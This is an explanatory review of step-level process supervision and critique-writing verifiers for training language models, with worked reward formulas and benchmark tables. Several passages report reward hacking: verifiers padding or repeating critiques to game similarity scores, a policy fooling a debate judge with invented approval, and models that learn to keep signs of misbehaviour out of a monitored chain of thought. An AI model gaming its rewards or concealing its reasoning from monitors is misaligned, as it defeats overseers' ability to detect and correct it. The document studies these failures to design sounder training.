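A model that critiques individual steps needs steps that make sense by themselves. Researchers often split solutions at blank lines, which can separate a sentence from the equation it introduces. Xiong and colleagues wrote rules under which each step serves a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation, and ends when the purpose changes. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divide correct solutions by these rules, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the results to mark step boundaries as they generated solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model's solutions fell from an average of 9.9 steps to 6.8, with no change in accuracy. Fewer steps also make the next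 stage less expensive, because it requires many calculations per step.

### Labels from sampled continuations

To label a step without human help, Xiong and colleagues have the policy continue the solution from the end of that step 16 times, then compare the final answers with the answer key. The success rate after step $i$ is

$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}}$$

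The success rate before the step is $\hat{Q}_{i-1}$, which comes from continuations that start where the previous step ended. A simple rule from earlier research labels a step good if any continuation after it succeeds, so that $\hat{Q}_i > 0$. The researchers compared this with rules that measure progress. One labels a step good only if

$$\frac{\hat{Q}_i}{\hat{Q}_{i-1}} > \gamma$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ was 0.7 for their larger model.

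Suppose the policy continues a solution ten times from just before a step and ten times from just after it, and 6 continuations succeed from before the step but only 1 from after it. The simple rule labels the step good because one continuation succeeded. The ratio rule labels it bad because the ratio is $0.1/0.6 \approx 0.17$. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the fall, since if the success rate were still 60%, ten continuations would produce one success or none only about once in 600 tries.

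Xiong and colleagues also tried a rule that adds to $\hat{Q}_i$ the weighted change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. Here, that chance falls from $1 - 0.4^4 \approx 0.97$ to $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. With their weight of 0.8, the total is $0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.63 \approx -0.40$, and a step with a negative total counts as bad.

All of these rules measure how likely this particular policy is to reach the answer. A step's truth affects the label only through that probability, so the label may not match whether the step is true, as these invented cases show.

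| The step | Successes before | Successes after | Any-success rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the policy rarely recovers | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Good | Bad |
| False, but the policy often notices and corrects it | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Good | Good |
| Unjustified, but happens to lead to the right answer | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Good | Good |
| True, but leads to a method the policy handles badly | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Good | Bad |

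The second case occurs when the policy recovers from its error. A policy that has added 50 and 33 may later correct the double counting by subtracting 16, and every continuation that does so counts in favor of the false step. A more capable policy recovers more often, so its false steps are harder to detect from continuations. The third case is like the solution that rounds 16.67 up to 17 without justification and still arrives at 67.

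Labels can also be wrong by chance. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a harmless step, two independent samples of 16 continuations will still produce a ratio of 0.7 or less about 17% of the time. More continuations would reduce this error but would not correct for recovery or lucky mistakes, which bias the label in the same direction each time. Labeling steps from 40,000 problems with the larger model already took about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

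The method also depends on outcomes, whereas human step labels need not. Uesato and colleagues argue that process feedback removes a reason to tamper with the evaluation. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. It gains nothing from this if people rate each action on its merits, but the incentive returns if the ratings depend on later outcomes. This may be hard to avoid with AI agents because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

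### Training a judge to explain its verdicts

For each training example, the judge reads the problem, the steps so far and the new step. It then writes an analysis that ends with "Positive" or "Negative", and it receives a reward of 1 if this verdict matches the label from the sampled continuations and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a wrong explanation with the right verdict gets the same reward as a correct one. Feedback on the steps of the critique itself would address this. The label also differs slightly from what the judge is prompted to decide, which is whether the step contains an explicit error. Because the label comes from sampled continuations, a judge that approves a correct step may lose its reward if the step leads to a method that the policy carries out poorly.

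Xiong and colleagues ran into two problems during training. Under the any-success rule, about 70% of the smaller model's steps had good labels, so a judge could do well by approving nearly everything. They discarded enough good examples to leave equal numbers of good and bad ones. The judge also became too consistent. It wrote four analyses of each step, and when all four reached the same verdict, they earned the same reward, so the judge had nothing to learn from. They kept the verdicts more varied by changing the training algorithm to allow larger increases in the probability of rare outputs.

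The judges were tested on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Each score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with right final answers and its accuracy on solutions with wrong ones. These scores are for judges trained on ratio labels.

| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
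| Gives a verdict only, trained on fixed examples | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Gives a verdict only, trained by reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Writes an analysis first, trained by reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Writing an analysis added less than 2 points for the small judge and nearly 13 for the larger one, so a written critique apparently helps only if the model can reason well enough to use it. Balanced examples mattered just as much. Without them, the larger judge approved too many steps and its score also fell to 47.9. The progress rules gave better labels than the any-success rule, with scores of 60.5 and 61.9 against 53.8. Since people marked the steps in ProcessBench, these results show that labels from continuations carry information about real mistakes, even though some of the labels are wrong.

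The judge can also guide a search. The policy writes one step at a time and rewrites any step the judge rejects, trying again up to five times. This raised the larger model's average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems from 57.4% to 63.3%. A judge that learned from the same labels without writing analyses raised it to 61.3%. The search discarded about 295 tokens for every 653 it kept.

Xiong and colleagues also used the judge to improve the policy. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept those with correct answers and used the judge's average step score to choose the best. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions raised accuracy from 60.1% to 63.0%. Choosing by the answer alone gave 60.9%, and the best judge that wrote no analysis gave 61.9%. Written critiques therefore added about one point here, much less than on ProcessBench.

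This form of training gives the policy little chance to learn to exploit the judge's errors, because the policy learns from one selected set of solutions, all with correct answers. A policy trained directly on step scores would have repeated chances to discover what the judge wrongly approves, which is why *VeriGate* considers it risky to use such scores as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* likewise argues that a learned step scorer brings back the exploitable reward that RLVR had removed for final answers. It proposes instead writing a program that checks each step against a declared specification, which requires steps formal enough to be specified.

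### One model as author and critic

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) combines the policy and the critic in one model with 1.5 billion parameters. After each reasoning step, the model writes a short critique, marks the step right or wrong, and continues. It learned this format from about 5,000 of its own solutions with critiques by GPT-5, and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

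Nobody labels the intermediate steps during this training. The model earns a reward for its reasoning if the final answer is right, and a separate reward, applied only to the text of its critiques, if the last critique judges that answer correctly. Suppose a solution ends in the wrong answer, 83, and the last critique marks it as wrong. The reasoning earns nothing, but all the critiques earn the full reward, even earlier ones that overlooked the mistake or objected to a correct step. Xu and colleagues expect these misplaced rewards to average out, because critics that misjudge early steps should also misjudge more final answers. Rewarding correct answers improves intermediate reasoning in a similar way.

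The critique reward improved the critiques. With rewards for reasoning and format only, the model caught about 32% of wrong steps and approved 94% of right ones. Adding the critique reward changed these figures to 57% and 85%. The harmonic mean of the two rates, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 46.4 to 67.4. The best of seven separate process reward models scored 65.9 on the same solutions, even though the researchers had used the labels to choose its cutoff for each benchmark.

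GPT-5-mini labeled the steps as right or wrong, and it may be too strict. On one benchmark it marked 19% of steps as wrong, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 10%. By GPT-5-mini's labels, about half of the steps that the critic rejected were right. Most steps are right, so rejecting even a small share of them produces many false alarms. The critic also missed real errors, including a conversion of 3 million parsecs to 3,000.

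One example shows the advantage of judging a step directly. In a lottery problem, the model briefly considered a formula that would give a probability of 1/15. The critique rejected the formula, and the model repeated its earlier calculation and gave the correct answer, 1/115. Because the model recovers easily here, labels from continuations would probably mark the false step as harmless.

The model solved 48.4% of problems on the first attempt, up from 41.2% before training. Switching off the critiques at test time made almost no difference (48.5%), so writing them does not seem to help the model correct its work as it goes. Training on the answer key would probably also raise accuracy without any critiques, so the comparison with the untrained model doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on critiques.

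Xu and colleagues also tried using a written critique's verdict on each reasoning step as an additional reward for that step. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by 1.2 points, but the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts fell by 0.5 points. The gain was too small to distinguish from noise, and they do not consider it robust. They tested only one small model and one way of calculating the reward, so a better critic or a different formula might do more.

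### Checking a flaw without solving the problem

Step judgements could also make the judge's task in a debate easier. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who must rule on the final answer has extra work whenever the critic finds a real flaw. A faulty solution can still end in the right answer, so to rule correctly, the judge has to solve the problem independently and compare the results.

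For the solution that rounds 16.67 up to 17, a judge of the reasoning can uphold the critic's objection just by checking the counterexample, the integers up to 98. A judge of the answer has to redo the count, which shows that 67 is correct and the proposer should win. The recount is easy here, but on a competition problem it may take pages of work.

Debate is supposed to help weak judges because checking a flaw is easier than finding one. If judges have to derive the answer anyway, much of that advantage disappears, particularly for those who need it most. The transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed are consistent with this, since the judges that benefited from a critic had worked through the problem themselves in nearly all of their correct verdicts.

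In a debate about reasoning, the critic would name a step and say what is wrong with it. The judge would rule only on that objection, and the ruling would set the reward for the step. This resembles the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the judge checks a single disputed step of a written-out argument. The proposer would lose the reward for an unjustified step even if the answer was correct, and the critic would no longer lose for raising a valid objection when the answer was correct.

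The change would also make minor objections more useful to the critic. DeepMind's critic rarely won a majority of votes by nitpicking, but it might do so regularly if any gap in the reasoning were enough to win. The proposer might then respond with long, defensive solutions. The judge would need a standard for which flaws count. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake would only partly work, because a judge would have to know the solution to tell whether reaching it requires undoing a step. Judging steps also wouldn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the critic can't say which step to check.

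Kenton and colleagues present the problem as a limitation of their experiment, and they did not train with a judge that evaluated reasoning. Their attempt to have the proposer write short numbered steps failed, but it included no critic to point out the faulty step, so the question remains open.

### Rewards for visible reasoning

Lightman and colleagues regard process supervision as the safer method because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But the reward depends on what the model writes, and Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps do not necessarily represent the network's computation of the answer. They consider this especially important in areas where a model might deceive. A model can earn step rewards by reasoning better, or by reaching its answer as before and writing steps that the critic will approve. In the second case its written reasoning becomes less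 faithful, or less accurate about how the model reached the answer. Pan and colleagues treat this kind of failure as one result of the general tension between optimizing an imperfect reward and improving the reasoning it is meant to measure.

Faithfulness matters because people can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of bad intentions. A model that is penalized for what it writes there may learn to leave those signs out and still misbehave. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to hide the chain of thought from graders. A grader that never sees the reasoning can't reward a model for making it look better, but it also can't correct a false step or recognize a lucky answer, as process supervision is meant to do.

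A model can avoid part of this conflict by reasoning privately and then writing a separate solution, as DeepMind's debaters did. The critic can judge the steps of the solution while the private reasoning stays ungraded. Little is lost for a mathematical proof, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on how the model found it. The separation is less useful when people want to know why a model acted as it did. If an agent deletes a file and explains that it was a duplicate, a critic can check whether the file was a duplicate, but not whether the agent deleted it for that reason.

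StepWiser and Stepwise Think-Critique both judge the chain of thought itself. This seems to pose little immediate risk on mathematics problems, where developers mostly want the calculation to be right. But if the same rewards were applied to an agent's private reasoning, they would directly affect the text that developers rely on to notice misbehavior.

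## Verifiers that write a critique before their verdict

The larger StepWiser judge scored nearly 13 points higher when it wrote an analysis before its verdict. A learned verifier can also write a critique of a complete answer, then use that critique to score the answer. People can read the critique, but its main purpose is to make the score more accurate.

### How writing adds computation

A conventional reward model reads a question and an answer and produces a number in one pass through its network, so an answer that is hard to check gets no extra computation. To reject the answer 83 in the counting problem, it would have to detect the double counting within that pass. A verifier that critiques the answer first can write that 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3, then use that sentence to reach its verdict. Each word it writes takes another pass through the network, and each pass can build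 on the words before it.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) turned checking into ordinary text prediction. Their model writes out its reasoning about a solution and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". To use still more computation, the model can write $K$ critiques $c_1, \dots, c_K$ of the same answer $y$ to a question $x$ and average the results:

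$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

Suppose the verifier writes five critiques of the answer 83. Three find the double counting and lead to a probability of 0.05, while two miss it and lead to 0.9. The average is 0.39, so the verifier rejects the answer if its cutoff is 0.5. With only one critique, it would have accepted the answer 40% of the time. But averaging helps only if the verifier finds the mistake often enough. If four in five critiques missed it, the average would approach 0.73 as the verifier wrote more of them, and it would still accept the answer.

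*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) kept the numerical output of a conventional reward model but had the model write a critique first. On RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses, this raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 for one with 70 billion.

Researchers now call such verifiers generative reward models, and usually train them by reinforcement learning. The verifier reads two responses to a prompt, writes a critique of both and chooses the one it judges better. The reward is 1 if this choice matches a recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't, and the critique itself isn't scored.

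### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A coin toss picks the better of two responses half the time. Suppose a verifier finds a sound reason with probability $p$ and then chooses correctly, and guesses in all other cases. Among its correct verdicts, the share without a sound reason is

$$\frac{(1-p)/2}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the verifier is right 80% of the time, but a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. These guesses earn the same reward as other correct verdicts, so training also reinforces the critiques that came with them.

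*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two responses and explained their choices. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a specialized 7-billion-parameter verifier's. On mathematics problems, where a model can rarely guess the final answer, flawed reasoning behind a correct answer was very uncommon.

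In one example, a verifier compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right account, but gives better structure as the reason and writes that both are factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other account for its inaccuracies.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human-written one, so a critique that gave a valid reason the person hadn't mentioned could count as flawed.

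### Rewarding overlap with human critiques

Rewarding sound critiques in training requires a way to identify them. Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested whether models could reproduce the labels. When asked directly whether a critique was accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 73% of the labels, GPT-5-mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models instead compared the main arguments of each critique with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%, 86% and 73% respectively. These differences are large, although 49 critiques is a small sample.

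The critique earns credit if its F1 score against the human arguments is above 0.5. Precision is the share of the verifier's main arguments that match a human argument, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the verifier found. If the human identified a fatal error, only that error counts as a human argument.

Suppose the person objects to one false date. A verifier that mentions the date and one other main argument has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is enough to earn credit. If it adds a third argument, F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and the verifier gets no credit. This discourages verifiers from padding a critique to raise the chance of a match.

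With $R_{\text{process}}$ equal to 1 for a critique that earns credit and 0 for any other, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A wrong verdict receives no reward, even if the critique resembles the human one. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so a high similarity score there is probably an error. Without the rule, training stalled in its later stages.

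The extra term changes what the verifier learns from a lucky guess. Suppose it evaluates the same pair four times. Two verdicts are right for good reasons, one is right by luck and one is wrong. If only the verdict counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The lucky guess is above average, so training makes it more likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. The lucky guess now earns exactly the average, so training no longer favors it.

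Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had a human critique. When Wang and colleagues added the critique reward for those pairs and used the verdict alone for the rest, the verifier did worse than with no critique reward at all. They attribute this to inconsistent rewards. So they trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for the remaining pairs. A fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the verifier's critiques changed during training, so they updated it at every step, using the verifier's new critiques of the pairs that had human critiques.

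The verifier also learned to exploit the critique reward. When the reward measured only recall, it wrote far too many objections, since a longer list contains more of the human arguments. When the reward was F1, long training runs led it to repeat the same critique many times, which raised the measured similarity while its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed the model that calculates the similarity to check for repetition first.

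The 7-billion-parameter verifier averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper's summary column gives 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.) The reward changed the critiques more than the accuracy. Verifiers trained on verdicts alone more often used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while those rewarded for their critiques more often used "incorrect" or "unusable". The second group's critiques also led to better revisions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to change only what a critique called for, 87.2% of the programs it revised using these critiques passed their tests, compared with 82.3% using the first group's.

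### Judging one criterion at a time

Human critiques are expensive, and comparing a verifier's critique with one can miss valid objections. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks the parts of an evaluation separately. In its method, STEP-GRM, the verifier lists the criteria that matter for a pair of responses, judges which response is better on each or declares a tie, then picks an overall winner.

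They worry that a verifier might choose the winner by a superficial feature, such as length, and then fill in the criteria to fit. To discourage this, they use a second model, which they call a probe. It sees the prompt, the two responses and a single criterion, and says which response is better on that criterion. Because it doesn't see the other criteria or the verifier's overall choice, it can't simply copy them. It also stays fixed during training, so the two models can't drift into agreement. The verifier's reward is

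$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{criteria}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{criteria}}$ is the share of criteria on which the verifier agrees with the probe.

Suppose the criteria are accuracy, brevity and tone, and the probe rates response A better on accuracy, B better on brevity and the two tied on tone. A verifier that correctly picks A overall but also rates A better on all three criteria earns $1 + 0.33 + 0.2 = 1.53$. If it had matched the probe on every criterion, it would have earned 2.2.

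STEP-GRM also uses reference rubrics, which are lists of suitable criteria, to teach the verifier what to look for. During training, the same model recalculates the probability of each word in the evaluations it has written, with the reference rubric added to its input. The training algorithm then gives more weight to the words that the rubric made more likely. The finished verifier works without the rubrics or the probe.

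Chen and colleagues tested their verifiers on HelpSteer3, using another model to turn the human explanations into reference evaluations. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training of the verifier | Correct overall verdicts | Agreement with the human choice of criteria | Correct judgments on shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example evaluations | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
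| Then rewarded for the verdict only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Full method without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full method without the rubrics | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Full method | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Rewarding only the verdict made verdicts more accurate but made the reasons given for them less accurate. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline in the reasons.

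The row without rubrics shows a possible weakness of the probe. The verifier chooses its own criteria, so it can get more reward by picking ones on which the probe's output is easy to predict, such as which response is longer. Without the rubrics, the verifier's judgments were fairly accurate, but its criteria resembled the human ones less than they had before reinforcement learning. This result is consistent with the verifier exploiting the weakness, but doesn't prove it.

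The probe may also have learned some of the habit it is meant to prevent. It was trained on evaluations by a much larger Qwen model, and Chen and colleagues kept only those in which that model picked the right winner. This filter checks the verdict but not the reasons, so judgments that the larger model made to fit its verdict could have passed. The probe must still have been right often enough to help, since criterion judgments improved by the human-derived standard. On standard benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter verifier averaged 79.7%, a modest gain over the 78.3% it averaged when only the verdict was rewarded.

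### Turning human critiques into checklists

A similarity score reduces a human critique to one number, which doesn't tell the verifier what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that writes checklists. For each pair of responses, it lists one to five specific points that a good critique should make, for example that response B gets a multiplication wrong. A second model then compares the verifier's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

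$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches two of four points and omits the others scores $4/6 \approx 0.67$. If it contradicts the other two instead, it scores $4/8 = 0.5$. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is $1 + \lambda q$ for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This is similar to the reward Wang and colleagues use, but it gives partial credit.

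The checklist also helps when all of the verifier's attempts at a pair are wrong, because equal rewards provide no training signal. Li and colleagues pick one failed attempt and show the verifier the checklist results for it, without revealing the preferred response, so that it can try again. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed attempt, and the verifier trains on the revision as if it had been written without help. But when there are only two possible verdicts, changing a wrong one always makes it right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't by itself show that the verifier's reasons have improved.

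They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. They also trained verifiers with the earlier methods on the same data. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training of the verifier | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Also rewarded for overlap with human critiques, as by Wang and colleagues | 66.25 | 67.21 |
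| Also rewarded and guided by checklists | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In this comparison, rewarding overlap did no better than rewarding the verdict alone. The original experiment used different models and three times as many human critiques, so this is not an exact replication, but the result suggests that the benefit of a critique reward depends on its design.

The checklist writer also needed continued training. Li and colleagues updated it during training so that its checklists would give higher scores to critiques that led to correct verdicts and, where a human critique was available, to critiques closer to the human one. When they stopped updating it after its initial training, the Gemma verifier's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result with no critique reward. As with MetaRM, a standard learned from early critiques became less useful as the verifier's critiques changed.

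The critiques improved along with the verdicts. When Li and colleagues removed the checklist score from the reward but kept the guided second attempts, the share of the Gemma verifier's correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques' reliability by comparing them with human ones, so this measure has the same limitation as the earlier one.

### Checking whether an alleged error exists

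A verifier for mathematical proofs has to judge the reasoning, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems it finds in a proof and then score the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the training proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its scores came to theirs.

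When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn this reward in full by giving the proof the correct low score, even if its critique justifies that score with an invented error.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second verifier on expert ratings of critiques. It reads the proof and the first verifier's critique, then checks whether the alleged errors exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ multiplies the original reward:

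$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0. If a critique gives it 0 because of an invented error, and the second verifier therefore rates the critique 0, the critique earns $1 \times 0 = 0$. A critique that describes real errors but scores the proof too leniently, at 0.5, earns up to $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, a correct verdict keeps its basic reward of 1 however bad the critique is. Multiplying by the second verifier's rating can remove that reward, so the second verifier's errors also do more damage.

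After this training, the second verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed just as accurate. Part of the increase may be specific to this rater, because the same model provided the training reward. The second verifier also checks only the errors that the first one reports. If the first verifier misses a flaw, only the comparison with the expert's score can reveal it.

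The first verifier then provided rewards for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and part of its reward depended on how accurate the assessment was. Using a lot of computation per problem, it reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results show that a system trained this way can write difficult proofs, but they don't show how much the second verifier contributed.

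### Whether checking a critique is easier than writing one

The second verifier is worth having only if judging a critique is easier than finding the errors yourself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this is generally true. They also propose that each further level of critique is easier still to judge, so a person who can't evaluate an answer might be able to evaluate a critique of a critique of it.

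The first test of this idea involved 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered a question. Others saw two of these answers, with the reasoning behind them, and wrote a critique that ended with their own answer. At the next level, participants saw the two answers and two critiques, then gave their own answer. Accuracy rose at each level on all five tasks.

But the later levels build on more work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with majority votes that took about the same total effort. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five separate answers or three critiques. The last column gives the better result from those two votes.

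| Task (64 questions each) | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11 | 58.13 | 60.94 | 60.78 |
| Mathematics | 66.29 | 82.50 | 90.62 | 86.61 |
| Chinese reading | 71.56 | 78.65 | 84.38 | 84.38 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.00 | 75.00 | 79.69 | 78.12 |
| Civil service exam | 69.69 | 84.38 | 85.94 | 84.90 |

In mathematics, the critique of critiques beat the best vote by 4 points, but on the other four tasks the difference was no more than one question, or about 1.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining several people's work, which a vote also does. On the two tasks with a third level of critique, accuracy rose again, to 67.2% in English (about 4 points above the best vote for the same effort) and 93.8% in mathematics (about 3 points above).

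The experiment doesn't isolate the difficulty of judging a critique. Participants at the higher levels still had to answer the question, but they also saw all the earlier attempts and the reasons for them. They may have done better because they had more material. A direct test would show people one critique and ask whether its objection was valid.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the earlier participants with AI models and used harder questions, on which the models mostly did better than the people. People working alone answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 68.8% when they saw two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, which was itself about 63% accurate, and to 70.3% when they also saw the model's critiques. It fell to 65.6% when they were also shown the model's critiques of its critiques. This third level also lowered accuracy with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both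 in mathematics and on an English exam. Nearly all the benefit came from the first one or two levels, and these results don't support the idea that every further level is easier.

Wen and colleagues found notable limitations in higher-order critiques when AI models did all the work. Similarly, in a test of 49 critiques by Wang and colleagues, prompted models were poor at judging whether a critique was accurate. DeepSeek's second verifier had the advantage of training on expert ratings. Checking a critique may be the easier task for people and still be something models have to learn.

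### Training policies on these verdicts

A more accurate verifier should be a better source of rewards, but training a policy on its verdicts may also lead the policy to exploit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps each. The first copy's rewards came from a verifier that had been rewarded for its critiques, and the second's came from a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts. Four other models compared the two copies' answers and preferred the first copy's 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest ties. The first copy's answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

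Still, model judges decided the comparison, and they may share weaknesses with the verifier. A policy that has learned to get high scores from one model could get them from the others without giving better answers. Li and colleagues provide a partial check, because one of their three benchmarks for trained policies, IFEval, uses a program to test whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum number of words. The other two, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rely on model judges.

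| Verifier that set the policy's reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| Also rewarded for overlap with human critiques | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| Also rewarded and guided by checklists | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

With the first two verifiers, the policy scored higher with the model judges but slightly lower on IFEval, which is scored without a model judge. This could happen if answers became more convincing without becoming more correct, but the drops are too small to establish that, since one point on IFEval is only about five prompts. The checklist verifier improved all three scores, though its gain on IFEval was also small, at about 12 prompts.

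These training runs were short, and judge hacking can take time to develop. The DeepMind judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments also wrote an evaluation before it voted. When no critic opposed the policy, it eventually fooled the judge with invented words of approval. A verifier's critique depends on the text it reads, much of which the policy wrote.

The verifiers also stayed fixed while the policies learned, so they could lose accuracy, just as the fixed MetaRM did, even if their critiques were sound when training began.

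## Critiques alongside tests, answer checkers and small verifiers

Persuasive writing doesn't help a program pass its tests, which is the main advantage of an external verifier over a model that reads and judges the answer. But a pass or a fail carries very little information, and tests cover only some of the ways a solution can go wrong. Critiques can help with both problems, and a verifier can expose false critiques.

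### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes 5% of bad solutions. A policy in training may attempt the same problem many times, and if it makes 64 independent bad attempts, the probability that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

On average, about three solutions pass. If only one passes, it receives a reward of 1 while the group average is 0.016, so the next update makes similar solutions more likely.

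The damage is greatest on hard problems. About 5% of the solutions that pass are bad when half of the policy's attempts are right, but about five in six are bad when only 1% are right, so training then mostly reinforces bad solutions. Attempts by one policy aren't independent, because they tend to share mistakes. This lowers the chance of at least one false pass below 96%, but it also means that a mistake the tests miss will probably appear in many attempts.

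A critic could look for an input that the tests don't cover. If the critic exposed four in five of the bad solutions that pass the tests, the rate of false passes would fall from 5% to 1%. The chance that at least one of 64 bad attempts passes both the tests and the critic would still be 47%.

When every attempt at a problem earns 0, the policy learns nothing from comparing them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that this was common. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from an answer key, it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. Its accuracy had stopped improving after about 120 training steps, and training on eight times as many problems made little difference.

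### A critic that chooses what to test

One way to combine the two signals is to have a critic choose the check and a program run it. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that must meet many requirements at once, such as a biography in which every fact should be true, or code that should work on every valid input. Checking all the facts takes a lot of work, and checking all the inputs is usually impossible.

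Let $R(a,c)$ be 1 if the answer $a$ meets the requirement $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer meets every requirement if the smallest of these values is 1, so the goal is

$$\max_a \min_c R(a,c)$$

This is the same game that debate training sets up between an answer and a critique, except that a validator's check replaces the judge's opinion. A round of training on biographies works as follows:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
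2. The critic names four facts in each biography that it considers false.
3. The validator, an external tool, checks each of these facts.
4. The policy trains on pairs of biographies, one in which the validator confirmed no error and one in which it did. The update makes the better biography more likely relative to the worse one.
5. The critic trains on similar pairs, which match an objection that the validator confirmed with one that it rejected.

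The critic earns a reward only if the validator confirms its objection, so bluffing doesn't work as it did in the debate experiments. To prevent invented quotations, the critic must also identify the sentence containing the false claim. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

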